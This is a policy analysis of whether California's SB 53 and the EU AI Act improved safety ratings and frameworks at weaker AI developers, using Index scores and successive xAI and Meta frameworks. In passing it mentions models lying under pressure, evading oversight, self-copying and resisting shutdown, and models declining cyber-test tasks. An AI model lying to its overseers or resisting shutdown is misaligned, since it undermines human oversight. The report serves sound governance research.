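China's national laws and regulations have the most legal force. They include a Data Security Law (2021), measures on generative AI services (2023), a rule on labelling AI-generated content (2025) and measures on chatbots that imitate people (2026). Together, they require companies to register their algorithms with the authorities, carry out a security assessment before launch, label what their models generate, record where their training data came from, and make their models refuse certain requests. A company that breaks them can be fined up to 50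 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of its turnover, compared with 3% in the EU. Regulators can also suspend its service, remove its app from app stores or revoke its licence, and some offences are criminal.

National technical standards rank below these rules and are officially voluntary. One of them, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out a method for the security assessment that the 2023 measures require. Regulators refer to it when they judge compliance, so in practice companies follow it.

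But no binding national rule or standard explicitly deals with frontier risks or says how to assess them. The instruments that come closest either have no legal force or don't apply to these three companies:

- Shenzhen requires an assessment of high-risk AI applications before use, without saying which risks to assess. Z.ai is based in Beijing, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in Zhejiang province, so the rule doesn't reach their models.
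- A draft standard from Shanghai lists dangerous capabilities such as helping to develop biological or chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. The part on evaluating dangerous capabilities then covers only cyberattacks.
- The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a national policy document, recommends regular testing, including for loss of control, but nobody enforces it.

The Chinese companies therefore face minimum legal requirements on content and data, but none on the risks that SB 53 and Article 55 cover. DeepSeek could complete every assessment that China requires without finding out whether its model helps someone make a pathogen.

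The institute says it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to keep voluntary promises, which are common in the United States, or to follow draft laws and standards, which are common in China. Chinese companies may publish fewer promises partly because they deal with their regulators in other ways. Even so, the institute attributes the ratings of all three largely to Chinese regulation, and reviewers were unimpressed by companies that leave planning for very advanced AI entirely to the government. Anyone using these companies as a comparison group for SB 53 will also have to allow for changes in Chinese law. China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the labelling rule and the chatbot measures date from 2025 and 2026, so the Chinese companies' duties were changing at about the same time as other companies'.

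### Mistral's objection

Mistral came last in the Summer 2026 Index, although it is based in the EU, signed the whole Code, and is easy for the regulator to reach. If the laws raise the weakest developers, the effect should be easiest to see there. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that he had expected Mistral to have done more, given Europe's record on AI safety.

According to Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, Mistral told AFP that the institute had designed the Index for closed models and that this penalises open-weight ones. Mistral said that companies using an open-weight model decide how to adjust and deploy it, and can build the safety controls they need.

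A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can filter requests, watch for misuse, ban users and fix a weakness for everybody at once. An open-weight model runs wherever the person who downloaded it chooses, and the developer doesn't see what happens there. That person can add filters or retrain the model to remove its refusals. A bank that runs Mistral's model on its own computers is better placed than Mistral to decide what the model should refuse, and a rating that counts only the developer's own controls will miss any the bank has added.

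Only a few of the Index's indicators depend on who runs the model, though. Besides the protection of safeguards from later retraining, the clearest case is watermarking, because a user who controls the software can often switch the watermark off. User privacy might even favour Mistral, since people who run a model themselves need not send the company any data. Publishing system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives its model) matters less when each deployer writes its own. Most other indicators, such as whether a company has a safety framework or protects whistleblowers, apply equally to any developer.

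Mistral would still fail even after a generous correction. The objection is strongest in the current-harms domain, where Mistral got an F. Z.ai, which also publishes its weights, got a C− there, worth 1.7 points. If Mistral had the same grade, its overall score would rise by at most 1.7 ÷ 6, or 0.28, from 0.33 to 0.61. That is still a failing score, above DeepSeek's and just below xAI's.

Open release also makes testing before release more important. A company that discovers a dangerous capability in a closed model can restrict access the same day, but once it has published the weights it can't take them back. Mistral expects its customers to build controls, but someone who downloads the model to misuse it won't build any. Yet the institute found no mention of biological, chemical or cyber risk assessments for Mistral Large 3, the model it graded.

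Mistral Large 4 shows why this matters. Mistral launched it in October 2026 and promised to release the weights by the end of that month. Its best result was 82% on an end-to-end cybersecurity test, which Mistral called the highest of any model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%, but Tom's Hardware notes that both declined some of the tasks, so the gap doesn't measure skill alone. A model that attempts the work is more useful than one that refuses, both to a company testing its own defences and to an attacker.

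Some evidence suggests that the problem with open models goes beyond their paperwork. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst in a tracker of how leading models behave as autonomous agents. This result is for open models as a group, so it doesn't establish anything about Mistral in particular. It also doesn't show whether openness is the cause or whether the companies that release weights also put less work into safety.

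In September 2026, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told CNBC that the American debate over AI safety had been a cover for his rivals' "negligence" and that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). He has a point about the rivals, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. But their failures don't show that Mistral's own models are safe, and Mistral could have described its testing in the institute's survey, which it didn't answer.

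Mistral also told AFP that it complies with the AI Act, which may well be true even though it ranks last in the Index. If none of its models counts as having systemic risk, the Act requires little of it. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that a provider of an open-source model below that level may be exempt from some of the documentation duties but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. If Large 4 does count, Mistral has to test it and reduce the risks, but Article 55 does not require it to publish the results.

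## Whether the lowest scores rose

Both laws cover xAI, and the European one almost certainly covers Meta, so these two companies' safety ratings should have improved if the laws had any effect on weak developers. The best rating for checking this is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which has scored xAI, Meta and Z.ai in every edition since December 2024 and added DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral later. One grade step, such as D to D+, is about 0.3 points.

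| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
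| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |
| Lowest score | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Evidence gathered until | 27 Nov 2024 | 24 June 2025 | 8 Nov 2025 | 3 June 2026 |

The first column comes from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). In late August 2026, the latest edition on the institute's website was from July 2026. If the institute keeps to its usual schedule, the next one is due in December 2026.

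The Summer 2025 edition is the only recent one from before both laws, because its evidence stops five weeks before the European duties began. By the time the Winter 2025 evidence closed, those duties had applied for three months. California's governor had signed SB 53, but it was not yet in force, so Winter 2025 is a baseline for California only, and an imperfect one if companies prepared early. The Summer 2026 edition covers the first five months of SB 53 but ends two months before the European Commission could fine anyone.

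### The lowest score

The lowest score fell from 0.98 in Winter 2025 to 0.33 in Summer 2026. Part of that fall came from the addition of Mistral, which scored 0.33, to the Index, rather than from any company getting worse.

Comparing only the companies rated in both editions removes the problem. Five of the weak developers are in both, and their lowest score fell from 0.98 (Alibaba) to 0.47 (DeepSeek). Mistral's arrival therefore explains 0.14 of the 0.65 drop in the overall lowest score. The average of the five fell from 1.08 to 0.84. The average for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind barely changed, from 2.35 to 2.32, so the weak companies fell further behind the leaders.

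Press coverage concentrated on ranks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta had climbed from sixth to fourth and that xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh. The starting ranks meant little, since only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth in Winter 2025. Meta did gain on xAI, though, going from 0.07 points behind in that edition to 0.67 ahead in the next.

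The result also depends on the starting edition. Four of the weak companies have been in the Index since Summer 2025, and the lowest score among them rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47, a net rise of 0.10 between the two summers. Of these four, only xAI, Meta and Z.ai have been in all four editions, and the lowest score among those three was 0.65, 0.62, 1.10 and 0.65 in successive editions. The minimum was therefore the same in July 2026 as in December 2024, although Meta had the lowest score then and xAI has it now.

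Both US companies made their biggest gains before either law applied. Between December 2024 and Summer 2025, Meta's score rose by 0.41 and xAI's by 0.48. Much of the gain came from safety frameworks, where each company's score rose from 0.35 to 1.50 after it published its first framework. The Future of Life Institute (2025) noted in its newsletter that Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, saw some progress in the Summer 2025 results.

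### Covered companies against the others

A falling score does not prove that a law failed, since the score might have fallen further without it. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are the obvious comparison group, because all three are probably below California's compute threshold. The comparison from Winter 2025 to Summer 2026 goes like this:

1. xAI changed by 0.65 − 1.17 = −0.52 and Meta by 1.32 − 1.10 = +0.22. Their average change is −0.15.
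2. Z.ai changed by −0.24, Alibaba by −0.11 and DeepSeek by −0.55. Their average change is −0.90 ÷ 3 = −0.30.
3. The difference is −0.15 − (−0.30) = +0.15.

Both groups' scores fell, but the American companies' scores fell less. If the American scores would have fallen as much as the Chinese ones without the laws, then the laws prevented a further drop of 0.15 points, or about half a grade step.

That figure depends too much on which companies are included to support the claim. The two American companies average −0.15, but one rose and the other fell by more than twice as much. The comparison favours the laws by 0.52 with Meta alone and goes against them by 0.22 with xAI alone. With both included and DeepSeek left out, the advantage shrinks to about 0.03.

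Another check is how often chance would produce a result at least this large. The five companies form ten possible pairs, and each pair's advantage is its average change minus the average change of the other three companies. The real pair, xAI and Meta, has an advantage of 0.15. Two other pairs have larger advantages, Meta with Alibaba (0.49) and Meta with Z.ai (0.38), so a pair picked at random would do at least as well as the real one three times in ten. All four pairs that include Meta have positive advantages, so the real pair's advantage comes mostly from Meta.

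The result here also depends on the starting point. From Summer 2025 to Summer 2026, xAI lost 0.58 and Meta gained 0.26, an average change of −0.16, while Z.ai gained 0.26 and DeepSeek gained 0.10, an average of +0.18. (Alibaba was not yet in the Index.) With this starting point, xAI and Meta did worse by 0.34, which counts against the laws. This is arguably the better test of the two laws together, because it starts before either of them, but it is no more robust than the first.

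This comparison assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the law, which can be checked against the earlier scores. Between Summer and Winter 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI and Meta hardly changed on average (−0.01), while Z.ai and DeepSeek rose by 0.58. The difference between these changes is about four times the 0.15 attributed to the laws in the later comparison.

The laws may have affected the comparison group too. Any of the three Chinese companies may have a model above the European threshold, and if the European duties improved their practices, the comparison would understate the law's effect. Changes in China's own rules could also have moved their scores. The comparison covers only five companies, and among the six weakest developers, the median change from one edition to the next, up or down, has been about 0.45, three times the supposed effect.

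### Which domains changed

The overall score covers some domains that the laws address directly and others that they barely address. The next table shows how the five companies' grades changed from Winter 2025 to Summer 2026.

| Domain | xAI | Meta | Z.ai | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D to D− | D to D+ | D+ to F | D to F | D to F |
| Safety frameworks | D+ to D | D+ to C− | D− to D− | F to D− | F to F |
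| Current harms | F to F | D+ to D− | D to C− | D+ to C− | D+ to D− |
| Existential safety | F to F | F to F | F to F | F to F | F to F |
| Governance and accountability | D to F | D to D+ | D to F | D+ to D− | D to F |
| Information sharing | C to D | D− to D+ | C− to D | D+ to D | C− to D− |

The Future of Life Institute published a decimal score for every domain in Winter 2025 but only letter grades in Summer 2026. In every edition, the letters are consistent with rounding down, so a D, for example, means a score from 1.0 to just under 1.3. From these ranges, one can work out roughly where each company gained or lost.

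xAI's six domain scores added up to 7.05 in Winter 2025 and to about 3.9 in Summer 2026, a loss of 3.15. Between 1.4 and 2.4 points of that came from two domains, information sharing and governance. Risk assessment and safety frameworks, the domains nearest the laws, account for between 0.4 and 1.0, or at most a third. xAI did get worse in both of them, but it would have kept most of its overall score if nothing else had changed.

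Meta's domain scores rose by about 1.3 in total. Information sharing contributed between 0.45 and 0.85, risk assessment between 0.1 and 0.5, and safety frameworks between 0.1 and 0.4. The current harms score fell by between 0.3 and 0.6.

On safety frameworks alone, the two American companies again moved in opposite directions. Meta rose from D+ to C−, but the gain may be as small as 0.08, because its Winter 2025 score was 1.62 and a C− starts at 1.7. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited Meta with strong threat modelling but complained that its framework dealt poorly with chemical and biological risks. xAI fell from 1.50 to a D. The reviewers found some useful thresholds in its framework but no defined authority for decisions and no body to audit or oversee them, which left the thresholds "effectively non-binding". The average change for the two companies lies between −0.21 and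 +0.09. For the three Chinese companies, none of which had published a framework, it lies between −0.19 and +0.24. The ranges overlap so much that it is unclear which group had the better average change.

The risk assessment scores are more favourable to the laws. All three Chinese companies dropped to an F, an average loss of at least 0.47. xAI and Meta both started from 1.18, and their average change was between −0.18 and +0.17. Whatever the unpublished decimals are, the two American companies did better by more than a quarter of a point. The result holds up fairly well if the comparison starts in Summer 2025, when xAI had a 0 in this domain and Meta a 1.0. Both have gained since then, while Z.ai and DeepSeek had an F and still have one. SB 53's reporting duties also ought to matter in this domain.

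It is the Index's best evidence for the laws, but it has two weaknesses. First, xAI's score had already risen from 0 to 1.18 by November 2025, before SB 53 applied, and its grade has slipped since. Over the same months Z.ai, which the law probably does not cover, gained almost as much, from 0.35 to 1.50. Second, the later fall of the Chinese companies may partly reflect how the reviewers judged them. In Winter 2025 the reviewers praised Z.ai as the only company that let outside evaluators publish their results without censorship. Half a year later they listed it among the companies with little of substance to assess, although it had answered the institute's survey both times.

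### How scores move when companies do not

Part of the movement in the Index comes from changes in the Index itself. The institute says that it keeps its indicators largely stable, and between the two latest editions that is true. Over the whole period it has changed a good deal:

| Edition | Indicators | Reviewers | Weak developers that answered the survey | New in this edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
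| December 2024 | 42 | 7 | xAI, Z.ai | First edition |
| Summer 2025 | 33 | 6 | xAI, Z.ai | SaferAI's assessments used for safety frameworks |
| Winter 2025 | 35 | 8 | xAI, Z.ai | Notes on Chinese rules; EU Code provisions; credit for signing pledges |
| Summer 2026 | 37 | 7 | Meta, Z.ai | Provisions of US state laws; indicators on incidents and military use |

One can estimate the effect of such changes from companies that gave reviewers the same thing to grade each time. Z.ai has never published a safety framework, so its score for safety frameworks should have stayed constant. It got 0.35 in December 2024, 0 in Summer 2025, 0.88 in Winter 2025 and a D− (0.7 to just under 1.0) in Summer 2026. The reviewers gave reasons for the credit, such as Z.ai's investment in a safety team. In the latest edition they also gave some credit for "signing" safety commitments, which one of them called generic.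 But the score for having no framework has moved by as much as 0.88 between two editions, and no change that Meta or xAI made to its framework since the laws began has moved its score by more than about 0.5.

DeepSeek shows the same thing for the whole score. The Future of Life Institute graded DeepSeek's R1 model in Summer 2025 and graded R1 again in Winter 2025. DeepSeek published no safety framework in between and answered neither survey, yet its overall score rose from 0.37 to 1.02. Some of the gain has an ordinary explanation, since its employees had become more outspoken about severe risks and the company had helped to write national standards. Two changes in method probably did more:

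- The institute dropped two tests of how well models resist attack, because it could not repeat them on newer models. DeepSeek's failure rates in adversarial testing had been the worst of any company. Its score for current harms then went from 0.85 to 1.67.
- The institute began to give reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain. It had warned in Summer 2025 that its method was "rather Western-centric" and might hurt the Chinese companies' scores. Reviewers now gave credit for the incident reporting that Chinese law requires, and DeepSeek's score for information sharing went from 0 to 1.74.

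The summaries of Chinese rules may well have made the Index fairer, but they also made Winter 2025 an unusually high starting point for the Chinese companies. Part of the apparent decline since then may be a return to their earlier level. The summaries stayed in the Summer 2026 edition, so they cannot explain the decline directly, but they make the crude comparison more favorable to the laws than it should be.

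Smaller changes in Winter 2025 affected the American companies. The institute moved its indicator on lobbying from governance to information sharing. Reviewers had marked Meta down for lobbying against safety laws and given xAI credit for Elon Musk's public support of SB 1047, California's failed 2024 bill. After the move, Meta's governance score rose from 0.85 to 1.28 and xAI's fell from 1.85 to 1.20, as one would expect if neither had changed its governance. The same edition added an indicator that rewards companies for signing the EU Code, which is a promise to comply rather than an improvement in safety. xAI got partial credit for signing one chapter, and Meta got none.

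**Survey answers.** The survey probably had a larger effect than any of these in the latest edition. xAI, which had answered it in all three earlier editions, did not answer in 2026, while Meta answered properly for the first time, and the two companies' scores moved in opposite directions. In December 2024 the explicit penalty for not answering was one grade step in the transparency domain, or about 0.05 points overall. Since then participation has counted as one indicator among several, but the answers also feed into other domains, so not answering can lower a company's score there too. In Winter 2025 xAI had no public whistleblowing policy, and reviewers relied on its survey response to learn who oversaw complaints, how independent the investigations were and how the company protected people who reported problems. Without a new response in 2026, xAI's governance grade fell from D to F.

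SB 53 does not require companies to publish a whistleblowing policy, so xAI could have set up the required anonymous reporting channel in January 2026 and still received a lower grade in June. If the missing survey fully explained its losses in governance and information sharing, it would account for between 44% and 76% of xAI's fall. The real share is probably lower, because reviewers also complained that the reassuring public messages of xAI's leaders did not match the company's commercial conduct or its stance on legislation. Refusing to answer questions about safety is also mildly bad conduct in itself.

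Only four people have sat on all four review panels: Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur. Between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left and Robert Trager joined. Outsiders cannot recalculate the scores with the same reviewers in both years, but a single replacement could have a large enough effect to matter. If five people grade every domain and one is replaced by someone who grades a company a full letter lower throughout, the company's overall score falls by 0.20, which is more than the 0.15 in the crude comparison. The top three companies kept almost the same scores, so the new panel was not harsher on every company, but it could have been harsher on those that disclose little.

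Reviewers first saw the requirements of SB 53 and the later state laws in Summer 2026, although they had seen the EU Code's since Winter 2025. If seeing the state requirements made them stricter even with companies that California does not cover, that could explain why all three Chinese companies dropped to an F in risk assessment at once. The apparent advantage of xAI and Meta in that domain would then be partly a result of reviewers having seen those requirements.

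The two indicators added in Summer 2026, on safety incidents and military use, are both in the current-harms domain and probably worked against the American companies. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of children and "nudified" photographs of real people, and Meta over children's safety, including a jury finding of $375 million. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover these harms. Meta's fall in this domain lowered its overall score by between 0.05 and 0.11 points. Without it, Meta would have gained around 0.3 since Winter 2025 instead of 0.22. xAI had only 0.57 points left in the domain, so it could lose little more. Alibaba and Z.ai improved there, Alibaba partly because its benchmark results were better than reviewers had expected.

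The Chinese companies' inflated baseline helps the case for the laws, while the new indicators and xAI's missing survey hurt it. The published figures don't allow a defensible correction for all of these method changes at once.

### What the other ratings add

SaferAI's ratings are a useful check on the safety-frameworks domain because they cover only that domain. In July 2025 SaferAI reportedly gave Meta 22% and xAI 18%, compared with 21% and 16% in the later assessment by Stelling and colleagues, which used the same number of criteria.

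Differences of one or two points mean little, since a lower mark on one or two criteria can produce them. The stability is still informative, because the Future of Life Institute described xAI's framework as a draft in Summer 2025 and credited the company with a formal one by Winter 2025. The final version seems to have done no better with SaferAI's raters than the draft had, and the Index's panel gave xAI's framework 1.50 in both editions. Neither SaferAI nor the panel saw real improvement in the second half of 2025, when xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU Code and the European duties had begun to apply.

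SaferAI's July 2026 update is the first that could show an effect of SB 53, but it is not fully independent of the Index. For the Index's Summer 2026 edition, SaferAI gave the Future of Life Institute the evidence behind its own assessment, and the panel then did its own grading. If SaferAI missed a revision of Meta's framework, both ratings could be wrong in the same way.

Stanford's transparency scores are less helpful. For the December 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM made its indicators harder, added new topics and shifted its focus from models to company practices, so the scores do not compare well with those of 2024. The drop in participation creates the same difficulty as xAI's missing survey, because a company that stopped submitting its own report would lose credit for anything it had disclosed only there.

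| Editions | Comparable? | Position relative to SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, December 2024 and Summer 2025 | Poorly, as it replaced many indicators | Both before |
| Future of Life Institute, Summer and Winter 2025 | Poorly for Chinese companies, somewhat better for American ones | Both before |
| Future of Life Institute, Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 | Best of the Index's pairs: 35 shared indicators and six shared reviewers | Before and after |
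| SaferAI, 2024 and July 2025 | No, new method | Both before |
| SaferAI, July 2025 and Stelling and colleagues | Yes, same 65 criteria | Both before |
| Stanford CRFM, 2024 and 2025 | No, harder indicators | Both before |

Only one pair of editions therefore has evidence from both before and after SB 53. Between those editions, the lowest score fell and xAI lost more than Meta gained. The reviewers, survey replies and indicators also all changed to some degree. Stanford's December 2025 scores could serve as a second baseline for SB 53 if Stanford's next edition keeps the same indicators.

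## Whether the weakest developers published safety frameworks

The frameworks are firmer evidence than the scores, because anyone can compare two versions and a change of reviewers doesn't affect them. By June 2026 only two of the six weakest developers, xAI and Meta, had published one. Both had started before either law applied. A source list from March 2025 (METR, 2025) links to Meta's first framework and a draft from xAI. The laws therefore did not produce the first frameworks, and any effect on these two companies would show in how they rewrote them.

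### xAI's draft and first framework

xAI (2025) dated its draft 10 February and promised an updated version within three months. It expected the draft to apply only to future models "not currently in development". That excluded more than it might seem to. xAI later disclosed that Grok 3 and Grok 4 both began training around September 2024 and Grok 4.1 around May 2025. The draft therefore never applied to Grok 3 or Grok 4, and xAI was due to replace it at about the time Grok 4.1 started training.

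xAI (2025) reissued the draft ten days later with the same promise, but no new version came in time. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that a watchdog group, The Midas Project, had pointed out the missed deadline. xAI published the finished *Risk Management Framework* on 20 August 2025, more than three months late and 18 days after the European duties began.

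In that framework, xAI (2025) covered two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control. It counted a malicious use as catastrophic if there was a foreseeable risk of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. It also set two numerical limits for releasing a model:

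- **Biology and chemistry.** xAI wrote a set of ordinary and restricted questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. A model must answer only a small share of the restricted ones, which xAI's next version gives as fewer than 1 in 20.
- **Honesty.** MASK, a public benchmark, compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. A model must lie in fewer than 1 in 2 cases.

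The limit of 1 in 20 is looser than it sounds. If each attempt at a restricted question had an independent 5% chance of success, a user would have a 51% chance of getting at least one answer in 14 attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁴). Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses a question will probably refuse a rewording of it too. But a practised attacker gets more answers than a plain list of questions would, and a model could meet the limit on average while answering every question on one narrow topic.

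The honesty limit is even looser, since a model that lied in 49 cases out of 100 would pass. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* also objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. That slightly overstates the problem, because people who oversee a model rely partly on what it tells them, so a habit of lying makes losing control more likely. But the benchmark doesn't test whether a model would copy itself to other servers or resist being shut down, which are the scenarios xAI itself says it is worried about.

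xAI also left open what would happen if a model missed a limit. It wrote that the expected benefits of a release "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark", so a failed test need not stop a release.

### The version for California

xAI dated its next version 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, and renamed it the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*. xAI (2025) declares at the start that it complies with SB 53, and it reprints the law's definition of catastrophic risk in a footnote. The same file ends with a disclosure about training data under another Californian law, AB 2013. Whatever else moved xAI to revise the framework, it clearly wrote this version with California in mind.

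The new definition lowers the threshold from 100 deaths to 50 and also counts serious injuries. Other additions match requirements in SB 53. xAI says that it reviews catastrophic risks, such as a model evading oversight, before it uses a model widely inside the company. Employees can report departures from the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation. xAI's "risk owners", the staff responsible for particular risks, must also carry out periodic audits. The institute's summary of the August text mentions no review of internal use and no audits, and the only whistleblowing provision it lists is that employees could warn government agencies of imminent threats. The additions are real, though audits are a weak check when risk owners audit their own areas.

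Much of the rest stayed the same. The framework still contained both numerical limits and xAI's statement that it planned to add thresholds tied to other benchmarks, though four months had passed and it had added none. The company set no limit for help with cyberattacks. It said that unnamed independent assessors had found its models less capable than a human professional at realistic attacks, and that it therefore relied on training the models to refuse. It was still working out which steps of a cyberattack it could block, as it had already done for biological and chemical weapons.

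xAI also says only that it *may* publish its benchmark results and a review of how well it follows the framework, notify law enforcement of an imminent threat, and shut down a dangerous system. The framework still includes the clause about benefits outweighing risks. xAI gives the sensible example of a model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands but might do more good than harm if only trusted defenders could use it. However, the wording is broad enough to cover other releases, and xAI doesn't say who would have to judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

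### The version for the EU

The latest version took effect on 30 June 2026, about a month before the European Commission could start imposing fines. xAI (2026) rebuilt the framework around the four risks that signatories to the EU Code should always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. It credited the Code for the terms in footnotes and removed the statement about SB 53.

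| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Malicious use, loss of control | The same, including SB 53's catastrophic risk | The EU Code's four risks |
| Size of a catastrophe | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | No figure |
| Numerical limits for release | Restricted questions and MASK | Under 1 in 20 restricted questions; under 1 in 2 on MASK | None |
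| Internal use | May publish the extent of it | Review before wide internal use | No separate review |
| Who decides on release | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Outside review | May publish information for it | May give outside testers and agencies unredacted information | No section on it |
| If a model fails | Benefits may outweigh the risk | Benefits may outweigh the risk | xAI goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable |

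Some of the changes are improvements. The June version adds manipulation as a risk and gives cyberattack its own section, in which xAI accepts that frontier models can already give attackers meaningful help. The company promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and may also run smaller evaluations after events such as a serious incident. In December, xAI aimed to protect model weights from a motivated non-state thief, and in June it added state-sponsored attackers to those its security must address. xAI also removed the clause about benefits and now says that it will develop, sell or use a model only if the risks are acceptable. On its face, that promise is the strongest in any of xAI's versions because it covers development as well as release.

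But outsiders can no longer check whether xAI follows its framework. xAI mentions acceptance criteria, safety margins and "risk tiers" without specifying any of them. It has removed the names of its benchmarks for dangerous knowledge and skills, and the list of steps towards a biological or chemical weapon that its models must not help with. The framework also no longer protects employees who report concerns, although SB 53 protects them regardless. In December, a reader with access to the test results could have caught xAI breaking its framework, but now xAI could release almost any model and say it had found the risk acceptable.

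From 1 January 2026, the attorney general could enforce each of xAI's numbers as a promise. Six months later, xAI had removed the numbers, as a cautious lawyer would have recommended. There are more innocent explanations, since public benchmarks go out of date and the company may have put the details into confidential documents for the EU.

The June version may also fall short of SB 53, which requires a framework to cover capability thresholds, outside assessors and internal use. xAI's text has no thresholds that a reader could apply and doesn't discuss outside assessors. xAI may regard the December version as its framework for California and the June version as its framework for Europe, but it gave both the same title and did not explain how they relate. If the June version replaced the December one, SB 53 also required xAI to publish a justification for the change, and the June version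 contains none.

### Meta's two frameworks

Meta published its first framework, the *Frontier AI Framework*, in early 2025 and revised it slightly on 14 July. On 7 April 2026, three months after SB 53 took effect, Meta replaced it with the more detailed *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The new framework adds loss of control to the existing categories of cybersecurity and of chemical and biological risk, and lists radiological and nuclear risks and physical autonomy as areas to watch.

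Meta's framework sorts each model into one of three levels. A "moderate or lower" model could not contribute much to any of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has identified. A "high" model could contribute much to one if released. A model is "critical" if merely continuing to develop it could do so, or if its release would make one of the scenarios possible and Meta could not reduce the risk. For cyberattacks, the level depends partly on measured performance. A model that fails a set of simple challenges counts as moderate or lower, and one that passes goes on to a harder set. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta gives no performance threshold.

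Meta's commitments are more specific than xAI's. Meta says that its Chief AI Officer approves releases and that a Director of Alignment and Risk runs the assessments. It also promises to publish a "preparedness report" with each frontier release, giving the test results and the reasons for releasing the model, and to explain any redactions where it safely can.

Some of the wording in Meta's framework seems to come from the laws. Employees can report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" arising from catastrophic risk, which is almost exactly the phrase in SB 53. The Director must have sufficient "human, financial, and computational resources", which is the EU Code's list for anyone responsible for managing risk. Meta appears to have borrowed from the Code even though it refused to sign it. The shared wording is better evidence of influence than the dates alone,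 though it does not establish that the law changed Meta's practice.

Meta's new framework covers more risks and explains decisions better than the old one, but it drops the company's firmest promises. Under the old framework, Meta would stop developing a critical model and would not release a high-risk one. Under the new one, it may develop or release such models "with mitigations", meaning measures that reduce the risk.

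### How the reviewers judged both

The Future of Life Institute concluded in its Summer 2026 Index that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. It also found that xAI had no procedure for deciding about release when a threshold was breached. The reviewers wrote that Meta's framework narrows what counts as a risk, leaves thresholds undisclosed and gives the board no power over releases.

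The criticism about narrowing refers to Meta's conditions for considering a risk. The harm must be plausible, catastrophic and impossible without a general-purpose AI, and it must either happen at once or be beyond repair. Some filter is reasonable because a company can't assess everything, but together these conditions would exclude, for instance, a model that made an existing kind of attack much cheaper, or one that did serious damage gradually while people still had time to respond.

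xAI's grade needs more care, because the reviewers did not have its latest text. The institute's grading sheet uses xAI's framework of August 2025, although the December version had been out for five months when the institute stopped collecting evidence. The June version was still to come. Reviewers had also graded the August text in the Winter 2025 Index, so the fall in xAI's score for safety frameworks since then cannot come from a change in the document in front of them. The drop reflects a different panel, stricter expectations or knowledge of xAI's conduct, and it says nothing about whether xAI improved its framework for SB 53.

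The December version might have earned a little more credit for its audits, its internal-use review and its reporting channel. It would not have addressed the main criticisms, because xAI still did not name a decision-maker or tie any action to its limits. The June version adds a condition for release but removes the numbers the reviewers found useful, so it could plausibly score higher or lower than the August one.

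### The four that had published none

On 3 June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect and ten months after the European duties did, Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had no public safety framework, according to the institute. One of them could still have published a framework in the second half of 2026, when the Commission's new power to fine gave companies covered by the EU rules more reason to.

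All four have signed safety commitments. Mistral signed the 2024 Seoul summit commitments, in which companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain what they would do if a model crossed one. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba signed commitments from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry. Signatories promise to appoint someone responsible for AI safety, define "safety risk baselines" and strengthen their assessment of misuse in frontier fields. A company that only signed these commitments would have told the public nothing about its own thresholds or procedures.

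The Index still gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D− for safety frameworks, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. Z.ai's team has at least ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety such as preventing jailbreaks. The institute's grading scale assigns an F to a company with "no credible framework", so the D− is generous. xAI got a D for an actual framework, which is at most 0.6 points higher and adds at most 0.1 to the overall score, since there are six domains. A company that cared only about its rating would therefore have little reason to write a framework as weak as xAI's, but good reason to write one as detailed as Anthropic's, which got a B−.

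### Frameworks that only the regulator sees

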